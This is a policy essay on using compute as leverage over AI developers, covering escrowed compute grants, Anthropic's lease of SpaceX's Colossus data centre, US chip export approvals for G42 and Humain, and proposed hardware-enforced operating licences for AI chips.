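The state should not benefit from withholding what it promised. Intel's escrowed shares show how a badly chosen rule can reward a provider for not paying. The government receives one share for each $20 it pays under Secure Enclave. When Intel's eligibility for payments ends, the government gets half of any remaining shares free, regardless of why they remain, and Intel cancels the rest. At $25 a share, the government would gain about $0.8 billion by paying the full $3.175 billion for shares worth $3.97 billion. If it paid nothing, it would get free shares worth almost $2 billion. At any share price below $40, the government does better on the shares alone by not paying. It may well pay anyway, because it has a contract to honour and wants the chips, but a compute contract should not create that temptation.

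Escrow protects a developer from hold-up because the state has already paid for the compute hours and cannot demand new concessions before releasing them. It also makes the threat of losing the hours more effective, especially under growing instalments, because a developer can be much surer of hours that a cloud company already owes it than of hours that depend on a future budget.

### What escrow cannot protect against

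Chips reserved for escrow can sit idle during a review, and their hours lose value over time. Half a million GPU hours is about three weeks of use for 1,000 chips. Leaving those chips idle during a 90-day review would waste 2.16 million GPU hours, over four times the amount in escrow. The cloud company could run interruptible jobs in the meantime, or the state could use prepaid credit. Even then, the hours would lose value as newer chips appear. If an hour loses 30% of its value each year, a six-month delay reduces the value of the developer's hours by about 16%, and the contract would have to add about 20% more hours to compensate a developer that wins its appeal.

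Money in escrow also can't support other projects, so a state that sets aside the full cost of a three-year programme at the start can fund fewer developers than one that pays each year from a new budget. For a programme as short of money as India's was in 2025–26, that could mean funding only one or two large models. The state would then have fewer developers available as replacements, though escrow would make its threats less dependent on having them.

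Tests may become outdated too. IMF targets go wrong partly because nobody can reliably forecast a country's exports or interest rates two years ahead, and Mussa and Savastano describe waivers and revisions as ways to cope with this. An AI safety test could become obsolete even faster. The decider could be allowed to replace it, after giving notice, with one of similar difficulty, but the state and the developer would then have a reason to lobby for a replacement.

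Escrow also cannot enforce a duty that applies after the last GPU hours are released. A ban on military use might last for decades, but no developer can wait that long for its final hours. The developer could instead deposit its own money and get it back in stages over several years. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups, which often have no spare cash.

The most difficult limit is the state's power to change the law. Intel warned shareholders in its August filing that its payments depended on Congress providing the money, and that the Department of Commerce could amend the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law. It added that no other part of the government had promised to support the deal, and that enforcing a contract against a government was "inherently uncertain". Paying a cloud company in advance removes only the funding risk, because the developer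 no longer needs next year's budget to pass. A legislature could still order the company to return the money, release the compute to a favoured developer or add a new condition. The contract can make such a change more expensive by promising compensation to whoever loses from it, but a later law might cancel the compensation too.

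## Anthropic's short lease on SpaceX's Colossus data centre

Private companies also supply compute for limited periods, and some of their customers are far larger than any developer in a state programme. One such customer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In May 2026 it rented an entire data centre from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX had taken over xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, so Anthropic was renting from a competitor. Either company could end the lease within months.

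Anthropic was short of chips and had been limiting how much customers could use its models. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold. SpaceX, by contrast, had spare chips. xAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, and was reportedly getting only 11% of the potential computing power out of its chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1, in Memphis, has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity.

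### The filed terms and Musk's posts

SpaceX had to describe the deal in a stock market filing because it was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added that neither side could give notice in the first three months and listed a total of about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites.

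In late May, Musk instead described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took him to mean six fixed months, after which either side could give notice. The June prospectus suggests a simpler explanation, that the 180 days were the three fixed months plus the 90 days' notice. On that reading, the lease could end in early November 2026 at the earliest, and would run until 2029 if neither side cancelled.

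When the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The press release did not mention this right, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX did not publish the contract. It told the US securities regulator that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic.

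A harm clause, if the contract contains one, may add little, because SpaceX can end the lease for any reason on 90 days' notice once the fixed period is over. The clause would matter only if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off sooner.

### A larger deal before the 180 days were over

The 180 days, counted from the announcement on 6 May, ended on 2 November. The companies had enlarged the deal by then, as Anthropic disclosed on 26 October when it filed to sell its own shares. The table uses the filings and dates that Cape Fear Advisors compared.

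| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Largest possible total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic expected to have all the new capacity in December 2026. Both sides also gave up their right to end the lease for several more months, so each evidently valued some security.

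Anthropic's conduct probably had little to do with the renewal. Musk said the lease was short at SpaceX's request, because SpaceX might need the chips back. In June he added that the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price, or that it might end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The disclosed terms cover price, capacity and notice, and there is no public sign that SpaceX reviewed Anthropic's behaviour before extending them. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported that Musk said in November that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts. That is about 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

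### What SpaceX would lose

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the unnamed client behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That share, about $5 billion, was larger than the US government's. Most of the rent is probably profit, because SpaceX has already paid for the buildings and chips. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst interviewed by Roytburg, said Musk would not want "multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle".

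SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It had a reason to play down its dependence on the contract, since a company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. But the claim is plausible for part of the capacity, because chips were scarce and Google already pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for compute. Very few companies, however, could take over a $3.1 billion monthly bill.

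If the chips stood idle for two months after Anthropic left, and SpaceX then rented them out for a year at 20% less, it would lose $6.2 billion in those two months and $7.4 billion over the following year, or $13.6 billion in total. If other developers were waiting to pay the full price, SpaceX would lose almost nothing. A shortage of chips therefore makes a threat to end a lease more credible, and it also makes losing the lease more painful for the customer.

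### What Anthropic would lose

If Anthropic lost these chips, it would also stop paying rent on them. Its net loss would depend on how quickly it could find replacements, which determines its outside option. Suppose the chips are worth $5 billion a month to the company. After paying $3.1 billion in rent, it gains $1.9 billion a month from them. If finding replacements at the same price took nine months, the 90-day notice period would cover the first three and Anthropic would lose $11.4 billion over the other six. If it took 90 days or less, Anthropic would lose nothing.

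In 2026 Anthropic could not easily have replaced the compute it leased from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the company's revised filing, puts its short-term compute at $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic said this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and it would be unlikely to have paid the extra if those contracts could have supplied enough chips. SpaceX's largest customer also paid it about $5.0 billion that quarter. The filings don't connect the two figures, but if they describe the same purchases, SpaceX accounted for about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power would be smaller, given the higher price.

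If Anthropic lost the site, it might still be able to serve its customers by giving them priority and delaying its next model. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The delay could still hurt Anthropic, because its competitors would keep training their models.

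Anthropic has also made it easier to leave any one supplier. Its main cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that the company spent years building to divide its work among four makers' chips. Anthropic is also arranging data centres for its own use, on five-year leases with $125.2 billion in total rent.

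The three cloud companies compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over its orders. But all three have also invested in Anthropic and use its models, so cutting it off would reduce the value of their stakes. SpaceX is at greater risk of losing Anthropic's rent. Cape Fear Advisors expects that SpaceX would be the first supplier Anthropic dropped, because its lease is expensive and either side can end it.

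SpaceX's leverage will probably be greatest in the spring and summer of 2027. It can end the lease from April, but much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere will arrive later. Once that capacity is running, losing Colossus would do Anthropic much less harm, and SpaceX may have more to lose from a termination notice than Anthropic does.

### A vague condition judged by a competitor

Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". He changed his mind after spending time with its senior staff, who he said had impressed him. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal had more to do with SpaceX's need for a prominent AI customer before its share sale. One of them, Gene Munster, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. His doubt was more about Musk changing his mind than about the wording of the contract.

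A lease condition against causing harm deters harm only if causing harm makes Anthropic more likely to lose the lease. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Musk would end the lease if Claude caused harm, and a 20% chance that he would end it even if Claude didn't, because he wanted the chips for Grok. Causing harm then adds only five percentage points to the risk. If losing the lease would cost Anthropic $11.4 billion, as in the example above, the condition would deter harmful conduct worth up to about $0.6 billion to the company. If the condition set a clear test, and failing it raised the chance of losing the lease from 20% to 80%, that figure would be $6.8 billion.

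The same vagueness could deter lawful conduct. Anthropic cannot know what Musk would consider harmful, so its safest course might be to avoid annoying him. It could stay quiet about a law he opposes or hesitate to launch a product that would take customers from Grok. There is no evidence that it has done either.

A supplier that wanted the chips back could also easily find grounds for a complaint. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Most of those violations may have had nothing to do with harm to humanity, but someone with an interest in the outcome could judge that some of them did. A state writing a similar condition could avoid much of this problem by specifying a precise test and an independent tester, as in an escrow contract.

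### The size of state allocations

SpaceX has leverage over Anthropic because it supplies a large part of the compute Anthropic uses. States seldom supply that much to a frontier developer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, with the research group Epoch AI, 2025) is a study of about 500 machines built since 2019. Companies' share of the machines' total computing performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and companies keep some machines secret, so the true share may differ. The fastest machine in the dataset in March 2025 was Colossus, which SpaceX could spare for a competitor a little over a year later.

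State allocations look very small compared with the lease. At the size given in June, 325,000 chips, the lease could supply about 237 million chip-hours a month. The table shows how long the leased chips would take to match several public awards, and an entire public supercomputer, in chip-hours.

| Public compute | Million chip-hours | Time the leased chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde's prize from the EU | 2 | 6 hours |
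| A South Korean finalist's chips for all of 2027 | 8.8 | 27 hours |
| Sarvam's reported six months of chips in India | 17.7 | 54 hours |
| Every chip in Britain's Isambard-AI for a year | 48 | 6 days |

The chips differ in speed, and South Korea's B200s are newer than many of those in Memphis. But even if each Korean chip did the work of three leased ones, the leased chips would match a finalist's full year of computing in under four days.

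Comparing spending gives a similar result. A Korean finalist's allocation for 2027 would cost about $60 million to rent. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every 13 hours in the third quarter, so a state's threat to withhold it would hardly affect Anthropic's plans. A state would have to spend about $4 billion a year to supply even a tenth of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate.

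South Korea's proposed frontier programme comes closer to this scale. Its budget for chips is 3.9 trillion won (about $2.9 billion), a little less than one month's rent under the enlarged Colossus deal. The comparison understates the Korean programme, because its chips will last for years, while Anthropic's payment covers one month.10,000 new chips would be a great deal for a Korean company to lose, but a modest addition for Anthropic, though a useful one while chips are scarce.

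### Scarcity and larger training runs

A shortage of chips raises the value of any promised allocation, even a small one. The shortage has continued even though supply has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

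Larger training runs also raise renewal value by making it harder for a developer to save up enough to do without the state. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year.

A state benefits from this only if its allocations grow too. Suppose a state supplies 10% of a developer's compute, and the developer's needs grow 2.5-fold a year. If the allocation stays the same size, it will cover 4% of those needs after one year and only 0.6% after three. Even Britain's plan to expand its public compute twenty-fold in five years means growing it only about 1.8-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, global sales would grow almost a hundred-fold in that time. Sales growth may well slow, but it would have to slow considerably for Britain to keep its present share.

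### Cheaper capability and private money

The falling price of a given capability tends to reduce a compute provider's leverage. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

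This matters most to a developer that needs a model of a fixed standard, perhaps to answer questions about public services in one language. If the compute for that service costs $13 million this year and the trend applies to it, the same service will cost about $1 million next year. A state that excludes the developer then withholds much less than it did a year earlier. But Epoch AI's example concerns the cost of running a model, and training may not become cheaper at the same rate. A frontier developer also has to match competitors who use the same improvements to build better models, so it keeps needing more compute.

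Private money has done more to make frontier developers independent of states. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would pay the full Colossus rent for three and a half years. The company has promised its suppliers far more than it holds, but it does not need a state grant to train its next model. Private investment did the same for Sarvam on a much smaller scale.

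Private funding could become harder to get. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies that depended on AI data centres for revenue. He had an interest in saying so, because he was presenting SpaceX as a safer supplier than its smaller rivals. But Anthropic has also warned that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. Nscale, for instance, has promised only to use its "best efforts" to obtain the money. If lenders withdrew, a state that could offer chips or loan guarantees would have more leverage over developers that had not needed its help before.

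### Developers that depend on the state

For now, the developers that depend most on public compute are those with little private money. They include university groups such as BharatGen in India, small companies such as Tilde that build models for less common languages, and start-ups such as South Korea's Motif. A state can influence their conduct with allocations too small to matter much to a frontier developer. But their models are usually less capable, so states have the least leverage over the companies whose breaches could do the most damage.

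An allocation could still matter to a frontier developer if it came with something hard to buy, such as public data or chips at short notice during a shortage. No state programme described so far has made such an offer to a company of Anthropic's size.

Governments also influence private compute supply without owning any of it. Anthropic's revised filing put its total commitments at about $895 billion. About $214 billion of that was for arrangements that someone could still terminate, or that could not begin until a supplier met conditions such as obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approval. A government that decides on one of those approvals can delay far more compute than it could afford to give away.

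## Chip licences that have to be renewed

Export licences are among the approvals that give a government this influence. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so the US government can decide which foreign developers may buy them, even if it pays for none of the compute.

Selling chips is also the clearest example of making a single large grant of compute. Once the buyer has the chips, they can run for years, and the exporting state cannot switch them off. It can only withhold the next shipment. If 35,000 chips ran nonstop for four years, they would supply over 1.2 billion chip-hours, about 25 times what Britain's Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

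The United States has approved some exports in stages and required licences for chips that data centres rent to Chinese companies. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence.

### Staged approvals for G42 and Humain

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the rules to countries including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because officials worried that China could get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025). The breach they fear most is therefore a buyer giving Chinese companies its chips or access to them.

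Under President Biden, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei, which opened the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would cut its Chinese ties completely. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42's licences were still undecided, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

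A month later the government approved a first instalment. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department was still discussing those requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals, and it promised to keep monitoring compliance.

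A partnership between the two countries permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, so G42's approval covered 7% of one year's maximum. Even if American companies took most of that total, G42 could hope for far more chips than it had received, which gave it a strong reason to keep its chips out of Chinese hands.

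It is hard to tell how much of their approvals the two companies have used, because they tend to announce capacity in megawatts instead of chips. G42's chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring online 200 megawatts of a planned one-gigawatt cluster. In October, Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

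G42 also agreed to let the United States monitor how it used its chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the company would build a system American policymakers could use to confirm that nobody was using its clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules. If the system works, the government won't have to rely on leaks or intelligence reports to learn of a breach.

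### An approval that ends in April 2027

In July 2026 the government gave G42 much wider but temporary access to chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, allows G42 and the related company Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. The approval then ends automatically unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. To keep it, the two companies must become American companies by that date or apply again, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application. Eight American companies, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, received the same access with no expiry date. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so it did not change Humain's access.

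The automatic end date makes the threat more credible, because the government can cut G42 off by doing nothing. But the decision to renew could still depend on politics, as Stone found for the IMF's suspensions.

Politics seems to have influenced the July decision. The government's published reasons include the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury during the Iran war, its investments in the United States and its export controls, but not how G42 had used its first chips. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the wider access as a reward for military help. A minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, because UAE officials and entities had invested in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Helberg rejected a similar suggestion at the February hearing, and TNW noted that there had been no finding of improper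 conduct. Whatever the motive, a company has less to lose by misusing its chips if its government's military help or investments can win it the next approval.

Officials may give more weight to an applicant's conduct in 2027. For a related approval, which covers military and other sensitive goods, they will consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The rule lists no criteria for chips, but chip applicants use the same procedure.

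G42 may avoid the review altogether. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW wrote, citing Bloomberg. A sale could remove the end date and the leverage it provides, but the government would gain ordinary legal power over the new owners and could reach their American assets after a proven breach. G42 would find it hard to refuse the government's demands because it is already building a five-gigawatt campus around Nvidia chips, which exposes it to hold-up.

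G42 has few other options. It has looked for suppliers besides Nvidia, but the UAE is "going all-in on US-made chips", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how trouble at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans. A second American supplier would protect G42 against trouble at Nvidia, but not against losing its approval, because the same export rules would apply to both suppliers.

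Refusing G42 would also hurt the United States. American technology companies stood to earn revenue from the looser rules, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The one-gigawatt cluster is for OpenAI, according to G42 (2025), so a refusal could delay an American developer too. The government could reduce that harm by letting OpenAI or Oracle own the chips, much as it did in October 2025, when it approved only American buyers.

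### Chinese developers that rent their chips

A developer that rents chips depends on the data centre for every further hour of computing, instead of receiving years of it in one delivery. Chinese AI companies have used data centres outside China to run Nvidia chips without importing them. According to Mondaq, the US government confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia. But a Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips.

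Since 19 November 2026, another rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month. The rule puts pressure first on the data centre's operator, who will usually want to buy more American chips.

Losing this access could seriously delay Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost the access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). A delay that long would give any company reason to bargain.

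Suppose rented American chips save Moonshot six months per release, and passing an outside safety test would raise its chance of keeping them from 20% to 80%. Passing would then save it 3.6 months on average, so it should be willing to accept a test that delayed its release by less than that. But under the November rule, a Chinese developer cannot remove the licence requirement by behaving well, because the requirement depends on who a data centre's customers are and how much computing power they get.

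If Moonshot expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, the threat won't deter it from a breach, however much it needs the chips. This is not a flaw in a rule meant to restrict Chinese access in general. Officials could in principle make individual licences conditional on a developer's conduct, but the developer would have to believe that good conduct could get it a licence.

Cloud companies can already suspend a customer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as deployable today. They have no such power over chips on a developer's own premises, where a licence built into the hardware would help.

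### How an operating licence would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can restrict what the chip does. The design can be used to require an operating licence, a small digital file unrelated to an export licence. The idea builds on earlier proposals for "offline licensing", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail.

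An authority, such as a government, issues the licence and signs it with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, and uses it to check the signature. The licence can also name the chip it is for. It sets an allowance, such as a period of time or a number of operations, and a meter on the chip keeps count. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner loads a new licence. In one version, performance falls to 1% of normal.

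Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Its *On Demand* product requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain features of their chips.

To renew the licence, a developer might have to pass an audit. If the developer has broken a rule, the authority doesn't issue the next licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a message telling it to stop. The authority could require a licence for all use or only for very large training runs. Chips without a licence could still be allowed to do small jobs or run approved models, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline.

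Whether a licence is measured in time or in operations determines when reviews happen. A three-month licence fixes the date of each review, but it runs down even while chips sit idle. A licence for a set number of operations is more like a grant of chip-hours, so the developers who use their chips most come up for review soonest. Smaller allowances give the authority more chances to refuse renewal, but owners must renew more often. O'Gara and colleagues leave open what size is best.

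### Turning a delivery back into instalments

With yearly licences, a developer that owns its chips is in much the same position as one that receives compute in yearly instalments. Suppose its chips will be worth $200 million to it over five years and it wants no further shipments. The table shows its expected loss, in millions of dollars, from a breach after it receives each licence, using the discount and detection rate from the earlier instalment example.

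| What the developer has bought | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th | After 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need no licence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensed chips that stay equally useful | 61.9 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 18 | 0 |
| Licensed chips that lose 30% of their usefulness each year | 51.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 7.8 | 0 |

Chips become less useful as better ones appear, so each licence is worth less than the one before, which is the opposite of back-loading. If chips stayed equally useful, the figures would be the same as for five equal instalments, and the threat of non-renewal would deter a breach worth 30 after each of the first three licences. If they lose 30% of their usefulness each year, the threat deters that breach only after the first two. A state could make up for this by also selling the developer newer chips, so that a developer in breach would lose the next shipment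 as well as the use of its old hardware.

Operating licences would also give leverage to a state whose companies sell chips at the market price. A customer who has paid in advance for years of use would have to pay again to replace the chips if the state didn't renew the licence.

Licences would also help with missing chips. Today, if G42 could not account for 500 chips, the United States would have to find them or penalise the whole company. If chips needed operating licences, it could refuse to renew the licences for those 500, wherever they were. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests this as a way to rebuild confidence between states when some chips have really been lost.

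### Who decides on renewal

A government that could shut down another country's data centres might use that power in a trade dispute, or against a company it disliked. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this danger and offer several protections. A licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of them refused. Some baseline of computing could always remain available. The mechanism would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter version in which all or most of a group of governments would have to sign each licence.

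Deterrence depends heavily on the number of signatures. Suppose three governments decide independently, and each refuses a licence to 70% of developers that have committed a breach and, by mistake or for political reasons, to 10% of those that have not. The last column applies the earlier condition to a developer that gains 40 a year from its chips, gives next year a weight of 0.8 and would lose them permanently if its licence were not renewed.

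| Signatures needed | Share of guilty developers shut out | Share of innocent developers shut out | Largest breach deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 34% | 0.1% | 55 |
| Two of three | 78% | 2.8% | 109 |
| All three | 97% | 27% | 54 |

If any one of three governments can renew a chip licence, innocent developers are almost completely protected from wrongly losing theirs, but a guilty developer needs only one friendly government to renew its licence. Requiring all three signatures denies renewal to nearly every guilty developer, but it leaves honest ones so unsure of renewal that they have less reason to comply. Requiring two of the three signatures deters violations about twice as much as either of the other rules. Allied governments would often make the same decision, which would narrow the differences between these rules.

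### Security, readiness and other suppliers

A buyer might also fear that the designers had hidden a weakness in the chip that would let them control or spy on it. Aarne and Petrie take this seriously and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend a public design that rival states review or develop together, with a justification for every choice. Because a good design doesn't guarantee that a factory followed it, they also want international inspectors to oversee production and examine a random sample of finished devices. They expect physical defences to be harder to check than software, so the states may need to design the enclosure together from scratch.

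None of these mechanisms is ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Versions built on the security features of existing chips could come sooner, but they would not withstand a determined state. The paper rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because many states would refuse to give one authority so much power. Sharing control among several governments would partly answer that objection, but the paper rates shared approval of training runs as speculative too.

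In one design, the extra circuitry would amount to less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. Time is a bigger obstacle. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the new chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034, when the chips G42 and Humain are buying now will be old.

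Buyers may also prefer a supplier whose chips need no licence. O'Gara and colleagues partly answer this concern by suggesting that governments might allow sales to more countries if they could monitor how buyers used the chips. Without licensed chips, buyers in those countries might not be able to get American chips at all. Aarne and Petrie would ideally have every state that can make AI chips join the system. A member could still leave by producing unlicensed chips, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for the others to react.

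The UAE has stayed with American chips even though G42's approval has an end date, which suggests that buyers will accept demanding terms while they have few good alternatives. Better alternatives could appear before operating licences are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that export controls depend on a few companies dominating advanced chip manufacturing. If a rival country sold comparable chips without licences, a state that insisted on licences could lose customers and any say in how they used their compute.
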